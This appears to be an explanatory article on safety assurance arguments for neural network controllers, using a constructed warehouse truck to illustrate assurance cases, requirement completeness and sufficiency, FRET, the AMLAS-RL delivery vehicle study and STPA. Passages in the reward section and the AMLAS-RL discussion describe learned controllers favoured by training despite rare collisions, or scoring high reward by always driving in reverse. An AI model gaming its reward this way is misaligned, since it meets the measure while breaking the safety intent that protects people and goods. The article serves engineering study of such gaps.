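# Safety assurance arguments for neural network controllers with incomplete requirements

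## What a learned controller and an assurance case are

A safety assurance argument is a written case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators and independent assessors rely on such arguments when they decide whether an aircraft or a reactor protection system may go into service. The usual argument starts from requirements, statements of what the system must do, and uses tests, reviews and proofs to show that the software meets them. This approach works poorly for a neural network that has learned to drive a vehicle, because its developers never wrote down most of what it does. Safety assurance for neural network controllers is the study of how to argue that such a system is safe when the written requirements cover only part of its behaviour.

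A learned controller is a neural network, trained on data or by trial and error, that turns measurements into control commands. It drives a physical system, such as a robot arm, an aircraft or a truck, which control engineers call the plant.

### A constructed example: the warehouse truck

The example here is constructed. No such truck exists, and its numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.

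A driverless truck carries pallets along a straight, level, dry aisle. A sensor measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead, from 0 to 50 m, and the truck's speed v, from 0 to 10 m/s. Ten times a second, a neural network receives these two numbers and commands an acceleration a between -4 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s². A collision is the loss to avoid.

The plant is the truck, including its motor, brakes and load. In the simplest model the obstacle stands still, so the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a. Under full braking the truck needs v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres to stop, which is 12.5 m from top speed and about 3.1 m from 5 m/s. Because each command holds for a tenth of a second, a truck at top speed travels another metre before a new command can take effect.

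A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. The most obvious hazard here is the truck moving while closer to an obstacle than v²/8, because no command can then prevent the collision. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which people intend to use the system. For the truck, these are the dry, level aisle and the ranges of distance and speed just given.

### How a network comes to control the truck

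A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Suppose that the truck's network has two hidden layers (intermediate stages of calculation) of 32 units each. Every unit in the first layer multiplies distance and speed by separate weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit with weights of -0.1 for distance and 0.5 for speed and a constant of 0.2 outputs 3.2 when the obstacle is 10 m away and the truck moves at 8 m/s. At 40 m and 4 m/s it outputs 0. This unit responds when the truck is close to the obstacle and moving fast, but training does not guarantee that any unit will be this easy to interpret. The second layer does the same with the first layer's 32 outputs, and a last step adds up the results and clips the sum to the range from -4 to +2. The whole network has 1,185 adjustable numbers. Once training has fixed them, the same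 measurements always produce the same command.

One way to train the network is to have it imitate human drivers. Developers record thousands of examples of distance, speed and the acceleration the driver chose, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's commands are, on average, close to the drivers'. Competent drivers are almost never 6 m from a rack at 9 m/s, so the recordings contain few examples of the emergencies that matter most. Small errors also add up, because a slightly late brake command can put the truck in a situation that no driver met, where the next command may be worse.

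Reinforcement learning does not need the drivers. A program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. The algorithm then changes the weights to raise the expected total E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a factor a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such methods can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, but relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes.

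A reward differs from a requirement because better performance elsewhere can offset a violation. Suppose the truck's reward is -1 for every second of a trip and -1,000 for a collision, ignoring γ. A controller that never collides and takes 30 seconds scores -30 per trip. Another that takes 28 seconds and collides once in a thousand trips scores -28 - 1, or -29 on average, so training favors the second controller even though it violates the requirement that the truck shall not collide with a standing obstacle. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers that controller's score to -38, but a 28-second controller that collides once in ten thousand trips still scores -29. For any finite penalty, a faster controller that collides rarely enough scores higher than one that never collides. The reward also applies only to situations that the simulator produces.

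A data set comes closer to being a specification. The National Academies call the data the specification of a learned component's correct functioning, and add that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that the network's response to an input between two training examples should lie between the two recorded responses. If drivers braked gently at 20 m and at 24 m, the network should brake gently at 22 m. Ordinary training encourages this but does not guarantee it. A data set also does not separate good examples from bad ones. A driver's late braking is recorded in the same way as other drivers' good judgement, whereas engineers can read, dispute and remove a written requirement.

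### Assurance cases and goal structuring notation

The current international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". An assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument backed by evidence. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, engineers call it a safety case.

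In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) traces how the practice arose. At first, investigators studied accidents, and the industry then required whatever practice would have prevented them. Later guidelines specified what developers must accomplish. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, but it gives no explicit reasons why meeting them makes the software trustworthy. An assurance case adds those reasons by connecting evidence to a claim through a step-by-step argument. Rushby stresses that most of these steps are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim credible without proving it, so a case can never be an absolute guarantee.

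Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a diagram language for such arguments that was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | a claim, worded as a full sentence that can be true or false |
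| Strategy | parallelogram | the reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it |
| Solution | circle | a reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | rounded rectangle | information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | oval marked A | a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | oval marked J | the reason for choosing a goal or strategy |

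Two kinds of arrow join them. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and runs from a goal to a strategy, another goal or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. A hollow arrowhead means "in the context of" and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, because a claim would end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means the author has not yet developed the argument there.

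A first argument for the truck needs only five nodes:

- Goal 1: "The truck does not collide with a stationary obstacle."
- Context 1, attached to Goal 1: "Straight, level, dry aisle; distance 0 to 50 m; speed 0 to 10 m/s."
- Strategy 1, below Goal 1: "Argument from the controller's braking behaviour."
- Goal 2, below Strategy 1: "From every state in which full braking can still prevent a collision, the controller stops the truck in time."
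- Solution 1, below Goal 2: "Results of 10,000 simulated approaches."

The argument is easy to attack in this form. Goal 2 establishes Goal 1 only if the truck starts each trip in a state from which it can still stop, the sensor reports the true distance, and the brakes deliver 4 m/s². The author can add these conditions as an assumption on Strategy 1, and a critic can then ask whether anyone has checked the brakes. A justification on the same strategy could record why the argument focuses on braking, for example because the racking leaves no room to steer around an obstacle. The link from Solution 1 to Goal 2 is weaker still, because ten thousand runs are a sample and Goal 2 covers every state. The author must find stronger evidence or weaken Goal 2.

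SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. Its benefit is that it gives developers, assessors and certification authorities something definite to dispute. Rushby complained in 2015 that GSN had no well-defined semantics for assumption, justification and context nodes. The 2021 version of the standard specifies that a context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. The standard also has extensions for larger cases, including reusable argument patterns.

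### The 4+1 principles of software safety

Safety standards for aircraft, railways and cars differ widely in their terms and demands, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, found that they share a few ideas about what an argument about software should show. They state these ideas as four principles and a fifth that applies across the other four, and call the set "4+1".

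Under Principle 1, safety requirements must address the software's contribution to the hazards of the whole system. They have to name specific failures, because a general requirement that the software be correct would not identify them. The example given is an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. One press of a key can register several times, so a nurse who tries to enter 10 mL per hour may set the pump to 100.

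Principle 2 requires that the intent of a requirement be preserved when engineers break it down into more detailed ones. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and failed to slow down. The high-level requirement, that spoilers and thrust reversers must not deploy in the air, was sound. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on one gear, and its wheel skimmed over the water without spinning up, so neither condition held. Two of the 70 people aboard died, although the software had met its detailed requirements.

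Under Principle 3, the software must satisfy its requirements, and someone must verify that it does. The example given is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose probable cause was a software error that shut the descent engines down too early. Testing had not sufficiently covered how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Under Principle 4, developers should identify and mitigate dangerous behaviour that no requirement covers. Such behaviour can come from a design decision with unforeseen effects or from a mistake in development. On a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth in August 2005, the software had been correctly ignoring an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier. When the back-up accelerometer also failed, the software began using the first one's readings again, because the design let a restart erase the record of the fault.

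The last principle, 4+1, is that the amount of confidence should match the software's contribution to the system's risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a computerised protection system shares its task with a separate hard-wired one. Because engineers judged the two to be independent, the software needed less evidence than it would have alone.

### What machine learning does to the principles

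The first principle is hard to satisfy because the list of requirements cannot be complete. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), specifying the correct output for every input is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning, so an essential part of assurance is to argue that the requirements have no significant gaps. *The Safety of Autonomy* attributes part of the difficulty to the tasks, because autonomous systems work without human control in complex environments, towards objectives that people have defined only partially or implicitly. A short formula specifies when the truck should brake for a stationary obstacle, but nobody has yet written down how it should approach a person about to step out from between the racks.

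Developers do almost none of the decomposition that the second principle covers. They go from "no collisions" straight to a set of recordings or a reward. The question raised at Warsaw, whether the detailed version keeps the intent of the original, then applies to those recordings and penalties. In the example above, the penalty of 1,000 did not keep that intent.

The third principle is easier to satisfy for small controllers than for large perception systems. The National Academies report that formal methods can certify robustness only against narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing. That conclusion applies to networks that interpret camera images. For a network with two inputs and 64 hidden units, mathematical tools can examine the whole input range at once, provided that someone has written a requirement for them to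 check.

The fourth principle may be the hardest to satisfy with a learned controller. In the Boeing case, the flaw was one design decision, which an engineer could have found by asking what happens to the fault record on a restart. If the truck's network commands +1 m/s² at 9 m and 8 m/s, where full braking would still have stopped the truck in time, the cause is spread over 1,185 numbers. Learned components also fail in ways that ordinary code does not. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, and they note that learning methods tend to make more mistakes on uncommon cases than on common ones. They also warn of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the system encounters in use, which can arise when the training data come from a simulator. Suppose the truck's network was trained in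 a simulator where the brakes always deliver 4 m/s², but with a heavy pallet the real brakes manage only 3. The stopping distance from top speed grows from 12.5 m to nearly 17 m, and neither of the network's two inputs indicates the change.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* observes that a learned system's safety has to be inferred from evidence about its design and performance, as in most safety assurance. Rushby gives the safety record of modern airliners as one reason to trust DO-178C, but learned controllers have no comparable record to show how much confidence a given amount of testing or analysis justifies.

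### The level that is missing

These difficulties stem from a single one. Conventional assurance, as Rushby describes it, expects an orderly development from requirements to specifications to executable code, with evidence that each level agrees with the one above. Reviewers check that each level includes everything required by the level above and adds nothing that the level above doesn't justify.

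Engineers could easily develop a hand-written controller for the truck through such levels. The system requirement is that the truck must not collide with anything. A software requirement is then to brake fully whenever d is at most v²/8 + 2, where the extra two metres allow for the delay between commands. A more detailed requirement is to square the speed, multiply by 0.125, add 2, and output -4 if the distance is no greater than the result. The code takes a few lines, and a reviewer can match each line to the requirement it implements.

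A learned controller can still have the first two levels, but below them the reviewer has nothing to match. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. It is easy to check, but it would be the same for a network that drove the truck unsafely. The weights determine the behaviour, and no requirement explains the value of any one of them. Training took the place of the detailed requirements from which a programmer could have written the controller.

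This removes the part of assurance that has worked best. Rushby noted in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, while some had been traced to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. Developers of a learned controller can still get the requirements wrong, and they lose most of the methods by which aviation became very good at making code meet its requirements.

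*The Safety of Autonomy* maintains that established safety principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still hold for autonomous systems, but that existing methods need additions and revisions. One addition is AMLAS, a framework for building assurance cases for machine learning components, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses as its starting point. Under AMLAS, a safety argument is meaningful only in relation to the wider system and its operational context. For example, a proof that the truck's network always commands at least 3 m/s² of braking inside 10 m cannot show whether the truck will avoid a collision without information about its speed, the state of its brakes and the weight on its forks.

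## Writing the requirements and finding their gaps

Nobody can trace a trained network's weights back to detailed requirements, so the safety argument for a learned controller has to rest on requirements about its behaviour, which state what it must command and in which situations. The people who write these requirements need to check whether they are complete (they cover every situation), consistent (they don't contradict each other) and sufficient (a controller that met all of them would be safe).

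### Conditions and demanded outputs

A requirement that a tool can check has a condition, which picks out a set of situations, and a demanded output, which is the set of commands the controller may give there. The truck's developers might begin with these:

- R1: When the distance is under 10 m and the speed is over 2 m/s, the controller brakes at 3 m/s² or harder.
- R2: When the distance is over 20 m, the controller does not brake.
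- R3: When the load is fragile, the controller does not brake harder than 2 m/s².

The purpose of R1 is to prevent collisions. R2 keeps the truck from crawling along an empty aisle, and R3 protects the goods.

Let X be the set of all situations in the operating domain. For the truck, a situation x consists of the distance d, the speed v and a marker f for a fragile load. Requirement i has a condition Cᵢ, which is a subset of X, and a set Dᵢ(x) of permitted accelerations for every x in Cᵢ. R1 applies when d < 10 and v > 2, and permits accelerations from -4 to -3 m/s². R2 permits 0 to +2, and R3 permits -2 to +2. A controller u meets requirement i if u(x) lies in Dᵢ(x) for every x in Cᵢ. This definition does not depend on how u was built, so the same requirement can apply to a trained network and a hand-written program.

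### Completeness

A set of requirements is complete if every situation in X satisfies at least one of the conditions (X = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …). For a truck with an ordinary load, only R1 and R2 are relevant. Distance and speed span a rectangle with an area of 50 × 10 = 500 units.

| Distance | Speed | Units | Requirement that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 20 m | any | 300 | R2 |
| 10 to 20 m | any | 100 | none |
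| under 10 m | over 2 m/s | 80 | R1 |
| under 10 m | 2 m/s or less | 20 | none |

R1 and R2 together cover 380 of the 500 units, or 76%. The remaining 24% includes some of the most important situations. At 10 m/s the truck has to begin full braking about 13 m from the obstacle, and no requirement applies there.

Developers can easily raise the coverage without improving the requirements. If they add "in all other situations, the controller may give any command", the set becomes complete, but every controller that met the old requirements still meets the new ones. Similarly, when the load is fragile, R3 applies at every distance and speed, so the set is formally complete even though R3 only limits braking and never requires it. Completeness shows that somebody has considered each situation, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the requirements they chose are good ones.

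### Consistency

A set of requirements is consistent if, in every situation, at least one command satisfies all the requirements that apply. Formally, for every x, the intersection of the sets Dᵢ(x) over all requirements whose conditions hold at x must be non-empty.

The truck's requirements fail this test. When the truck carries a fragile load at 5 m/s and is 5 m from an obstacle, R1 permits accelerations from -4 to -3 m/s² and R3 permits -2 to +2 m/s², so no acceleration satisfies both. The same conflict occurs wherever R1 applies. R2 and R3 are compatible, because any acceleration from 0 to +2 m/s² satisfies both. Training cannot resolve the conflict between R1 and R3. If the developers turned them into penalties, the network might settle on braking at 2.5 m/s², which violates both.

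Someone therefore has to decide which requirement to relax. If the developers exempt fragile loads from R1, every situation has a permitted command, so the requirements are consistent, but the truck's network still cannot meet them. The network receives only distance and speed, so it gives the same command for both kinds of load. At 5 m and 5 m/s, however, the requirements set a minimum braking of 3 m/s² for an ordinary load and a maximum of 2 m/s² for a fragile one. The developers would have to give the network the load as a third input and also slow the truck down, since stopping from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 25 m.

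### Sufficiency

A set of requirements is sufficient if, under stated assumptions, every controller that meets all of them keeps the whole system out of hazardous states. Completeness and consistency depend only on the requirements and the available commands, but sufficiency also depends on the plant.

Suppose a truck with an ordinary load is 10 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. No requirement applies at exactly 10 m, and a moment later R1 requires braking of at least 3 m/s². The truck needs 12.5 m to stop even at 4 m/s², so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. R1 and R2 don't prevent the truck from reaching this state. R2 forbids braking beyond 20 m, and neither requirement restricts the controller between 20 m and 10 m. It can therefore hold top speed until the obstacle is 10 m away, brake as hard as possible, and still crash without violating either requirement. Slow approaches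 aren't safe either, because R1 stops applying at 2 m/s and the truck may then roll into the rack at that speed.

The hand-written rule from the previous section, to brake fully whenever d is at most v²/8 + 2, does better. The margin d - v²/8 is the distance that would remain if the truck braked fully to a stop. While the truck is free to accelerate, this margin shrinks by less than 1.5 m in the tenth of a second between commands. The rule applies when the margin is 2 m or less, so at least half a metre is left when braking starts, and full braking keeps the margin constant until the truck stops. Together with R2, the rule covers about 362 of the 500 units, or 72%. This sufficient pair covers less of the state space than the insufficient pair of R1 and R2, so coverage is a poor measure of safety.

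The calculation assumes that the truck starts with a margin of more than 2 m, that the obstacle stands still, that the sensor is exact, and that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² with every load. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² with a heavy pallet, the rule is no longer sufficient. The rule also prevents the truck from ever picking up a pallet, because a truck that has stopped within 2 m of a rack has to keep its brakes on. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that safety requirements have to leave room for acceptable performance, or the system will be safe but unfit for its purpose.

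The argument pattern in the AMLAS guidance explicitly assumes (A1.1) that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct. The guidance leaves the evidence for this assumption to the safety case of the overall system. A reviewer who finds A1.1 in a safety case should therefore look for that evidence in the overall system's safety case, because without it nobody has shown that the requirements are sufficient. One way to obtain sufficient requirements is to compute them backwards from the safe states of the whole system, as *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) proposes for perception components.

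### Checking formal requirements with FRET

The truck's requirements are simple enough to check by hand. For longer lists, engineers use software such as NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Its users write in FRETish, a restricted English in which each requirement has up to six fields in a fixed order: scope (the operating mode), condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at which times.

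FRET then checks whether the requirements are realizable, meaning that some implementation could meet them all whatever inputs its surroundings produce. This is stronger than consistency as defined above because it takes later events into account. Suppose the developers keep R2 and add a speed limit of 3 m/s within 20 m of an obstacle. Beyond 20 m the truck can coast, so R2 always permits some command. But a truck that starts 30 m away at 10 m/s is not allowed to brake until it is 20 m away, when it is already over the limit, so no controller can meet both requirements. When FRET finds requirements unrealizable, it identifies the smallest groups that conflict and shows a sequence of events after which they cannot all be met.

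Translating requirements into a formal language can introduce new errors. A natural rendering of R1 would be "if distance < 10 & speed > 2 the controller shall immediately satisfy acceleration <= -3". In FRETish, however, such a condition is a trigger, and the controller has to respond only at the moment the condition becomes true. A truck that brakes for a tenth of a second and then accelerates towards the rack therefore satisfies the requirement. To express the intended meaning, the requirement should be written as "the controller shall always satisfy if distance < 10 & speed > 2 then acceleration <= -3".

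Pressburger, Katis and colleagues describe the same trap in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, which covers a NASA concept aircraft with a conventional control scheme. The aircraft takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings, with two mixed modes between. Over eight months of part-time work, the team wrote requirements for how the aircraft changes mode as its speed changes. Under one requirement, an aircraft in wing-borne mode must switch to semi-wing-borne mode when its airspeed falls to 90 knots or less.

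FRET found the first version realizable and produced an example of behaviour that this version permitted, in which the aircraft flies on its wings at 120 knots and one step later is in thrust-borne mode, the mode for hovering. The team had specified when the aircraft must change mode but had forgotten to require it to stay in its current mode otherwise, so the requirements allowed any next mode when no condition for a change held. They added a "stay" requirement for each mode. They consider the requirements for a mode complete if the conditions for leaving it and for staying in it together cover every possible case, just as the conditions Cᵢ must cover X.

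The missing requirements had made the set easier to implement, so a realizability check alone would not have revealed the gap. People noticed it because they looked at the example and knew how the aircraft should fly. The check did find a different mistake by itself. The team required the aircraft to slow from 120 knots and reach thrust-borne mode within 10 steps, but its speed could change by at most 10 knots per step. The aircraft therefore reaches the necessary 20 knots at step 10 at the earliest and can change mode only at the next step. In FRET, the requirements were unrealizable with a limit of 10 steps and realizable with 11.

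Formalisation also exposes vague wording. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, worked with an aerospace company on the software controller of an airliner engine. The company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The first requirement is that under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. Translating "sensor faults" into a true-or-false variable in FRETish showed that the requirements did not define when it is true. According to the test cases, a sensor fault means that a sensor's value is missing or deviates from normal by at most a set percentage. Monthly meetings over ten months established that "control objectives" meant only settling time, overshoot and steady-state error. The meetings also revealed a condition missing from the English text. The requirement applies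 once the difference between the reference and observed values exceeds one bound, and stays in force until the difference falls below another.

By the end, the researchers had added 28 more detailed requirements to the original 14, making 42 in all. The company's engineers had known most of these details but lost them in drafting, so FRET helped by prompting the researchers to ask about them. A formal requirement can also keep a weakness of the English one. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four such projects, including one on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. One of the arm's requirements is that the position of the grasping vehicle shall not equal the position of its target. If "position" means a single point on each body, the two can collide without breaking the requirement.

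### The semantic gap

Tools of this kind can compare requirements with each other or with a written model, but they cannot compare them with what the designers wanted. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap and traces it to three causes.

One cause of gaps in the requirements is that the operating domain is complex and keeps changing. Such a domain is called an open context, and specifying it completely is very difficult if not impossible. Even in a warehouse, pallets lean, people step out between racks, and the owner changes the layout. The system itself is also complex, and its sensors give it only a partial view of its surroundings. Finally, designers give the system decisions that people used to make. A human driver slows down near a blind corner without a written rule, but when the system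 replaces the driver, someone has to write that rule or hope that the training data cover it.

Developers can use machine learning to train a function that they can't specify, but Burton and colleagues argue that they then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, instead of deriving a specification of the intended behaviour. The AMLAS guidance still calls for concrete requirements that developers can work and test against, even for rare events such as accidents. In *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, Chechik (2019) adds that nobody can prove anything about a component deductively without a specification, and that there is no formal justification for generalising from a finite set of tests.

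The semantic gap explains why engineers can check completeness against a model but not against the world. The 76% figure is the share covered of a rectangle of distances and speeds that the developers chose. If they add a variable for whether the floor is wet and decide that R1 and R2 hold only on a dry floor, the same two requirements cover 380 of 1,000 units, or 38%. If they add moving obstacles, the coverage falls again. The warehouse is the same each time, and no calculation inside the model shows which variable is still missing.

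The model can also include unrealistic behavior. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) describes a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hit a wall. Unless the specification also says that walls stand still, which a person would never think to write down, an analysis tool can let the walls move and hit the robot, and then report that no implementation exists. According to the same paper, engineers who want early feedback on a design can learn a good deal from an incomplete specification with little effort, but a proof based on one can raise false alarms or miss real faults. In one analysis of an infusion pump, the engineers needed a much more complex specification to remove a single false result.

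Rueß and Burton divide possible operating conditions into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Requirements can address only known conditions, so the work is to enlarge the known safe area and discover as many unsafe conditions as the available effort allows. They admit that little is known about constructing the safe area systematically.

Developers can also shrink the domain instead of extending the list. Burton and colleagues report that makers of automated cars restrict them to certain motorways, mild weather or mapped city districts, and lose some of the intended function as a result. The truck's owner could fence off the aisle and lock it to keep people out. The statement that nobody steps out in front of the truck would then rest on the fence and lock, which an assessor can inspect.

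Hawkins and colleagues list the two usual ways to validate requirements for a learned component. Domain experts review the documents, or developers build a simulated system that obeys the requirements and observe what happens. This simulation best tests whether the requirements are sufficient when the simulated controller obeys them but otherwise drives as badly as they allow. A well-trained network might brake early in the band between 10 and 20 m and hide that R1 and R2 do not require it to. A controller that deliberately keeps accelerating there would expose the defect on its first fast approach.

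Large general-purpose AI models may help engineers collect requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations, and are rarely available as complete formal specifications. It proposes that these models suggest candidate requirements and scenarios, which engineers then accept or reject using consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This may bring forgotten knowledge into the list sooner, but the proposal is a research agenda, and someone must still judge what the list leaves out.

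### A published case: the AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Calum Imrie and colleagues at the University of York adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and apply it to a simulated vehicle. The vehicle has two driven wheels and must deliver goods to a target. There is one obstacle along the way, as well as several unsafe zones that may damage the goods. Three sets of 16 range sensors measure the distances to the target, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

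A hazard analysis found that about 20 or more time steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the goods at substantial risk. It also found that retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers the people sent to fetch it. From this the team derived three safety requirements:

- SR1: The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: The vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
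- SR3: On any mission the vehicle does not hit the obstacle, "with probability of 0.1".

AMLAS normally involves translating such system requirements into requirements for the learned component. The team saw no need for this because the network alone controls the vehicle. Each requirement here describes a whole mission, unlike R1 and R2, which constrain single commands. The team chose this approach because it is hard to specify a safe command for each state when finding good commands is the learner's task.

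The training simulator placed the vehicle, target, zones and obstacle at random. The reward grew as the vehicle approached the target, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The printed formula subtracts costs of -0.1 and -10, so it would reward collisions. The surrounding text describes these costs as penalties, so the signs are probably a mistake.

The developers tested the trained network on 1,000 random missions, then passed it to a separate verification team whose plan they had not seen. The verifiers ran 500 more random missions and 250 targeted ones in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. They also recorded 5,000 runs and used them to build a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each state includes the vehicle's situation (travelling, in an unsafe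 zone, collided or arrived), its remaining energy, and its distances to the obstacle and to the unsafe zones. The verifiers then evaluated the requirements using PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in such models.

| Measure | Limit | 1,000 internal trials | 500 general trials | 250 targeted trials | Model from 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
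| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collides with obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The team concluded that the general trials and the model agree with the requirements, but the targeted trials violate SR1 and SR2. It advised revising the plans for training and testing. The targeted trials are the best part of the evidence because they exposed a kind of start, hidden by random placement, from which the vehicle does worse on every measure.

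The requirements are weaker. SR2 sets a limit for each mission, but the team tested it against an average over missions. If three missions in four spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the fourth spent none, the average would be 15.75, slightly better than the internal result, but three-quarters of the missions would break SR2. The team should have reported the share of missions that exceeded 20 steps. SR2 is also ambiguous, because "for longer than 20 timesteps" could mean one continuous stay, whereas the hazard analysis concerned total time in unsafe zones.

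SR1 includes no confidence level. At the usual 95% confidence, a score of 60.8% in 500 trials has a margin of about ±4 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. A vehicle with a true rate of 58% would still score 60% or more in about one batch of 500 out of five. The margin for the 250 targeted trials is about ±6 points, so their 57.6% does not prove a violation either. SR1 also does not specify whether the vehicle must reach 60% from every kind of start or only on average over random starts, which affects how to judge the targeted trials.

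Read literally, SR3 requires only that the vehicle avoid a collision with a probability of 0.1. Its formula shows that the verifiers meant a collision probability of at most 0.1, but the formula contains another error. The model assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the goal, yet the SR1 formula requires a probability of at least 0.6 for code 2, and the SR3 formula requires a probability of at most 0.1 for code 3. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. Swapping the two codes corrects both formulas, and the reported results fit the corrected version, so the mistake is probably only in the text. A consistency checker would not have caught it, because it is possible for a vehicle to collide usually and reach its goal rarely.

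A collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, so the percentage must come from a different number of trials or a different calculation.

The Markov chain adds less independent support than its column in the table suggests. The verifiers estimated its probabilities from random missions of the same vehicle, so its 60.4% should be close to the share of those missions that succeeded. Its states also omit the distance to the target, so it treats a vehicle about to arrive like one at the far end of the map if their other values match. The team advises developers to assess whether such an abstraction still captures the important parts of the system.

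The three requirements also leave gaps. In the general trials, 60.8% of missions reached the goal and 5.4% ended in a collision, so in about a third the vehicle ran out of energy on the way. SR1 permits this, and no requirement restricts where the vehicle may come to rest, even though the team had identified the retrieval of damaged vehicles as a danger to people. Imrie and colleagues themselves mention another possibility, that training might produce a vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse. This could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries the goods, but SR1, SR2 and SR3 would all allow it.

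## Deriving the threats that the requirements do not name

The truck's braking rule, to brake fully whenever d is at most v²/8 + 2, is safe only if its assumptions about the obstacle, the sensor and the brakes hold. No requirement covers what might make any of these assumptions fail. A threat is any way the controller, its inputs or its surroundings could cause a hazard, whether or not a requirement mentions it. Engineers look for threats by hazard analysis, which starts with the harm to be avoided and works down to the controller.

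### Why the analysis starts from harm

Starting from the requirements only shows how each of them might be violated, but accidents also happen when every part meets its requirements. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought the ferries of Washington state to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and tow trucks had to pull the cars ashore. A reviewer who compared the device with its requirements would have found nothing wrong, but starting from the unwanted outcome, a car that cannot leave the ferry, would have given them a reason to ask what could immobilise it.

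Leveson and Thomas trace such surprises to dividing a system into parts, analysing each part alone and combining the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and are not subject to feedback loops. A controller and its plant always form a feedback loop, because each command changes the next measurement. Reviewing the truck's network alone therefore leaves out part of what causes a collision.

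### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. According to Thomas (2020), it can help engineers anticipate causes such as flawed assumptions and missing design requirements. The STPA handbook divides the method into four steps, and *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to reinforcement learning, counts deriving safety requirements as a fifth.

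Analysts first agree on the losses to prevent, which for the truck are injury to a person and damage to the goods, the racks or the truck. They then name the hazards that can lead to those losses, such as the truck moving while closer to an obstacle than the distance it needs to stop. Defining this hazard by the formula v²/8 would leave out a truck sliding on a wet floor, because the formula gives the stopping distance on a dry one.

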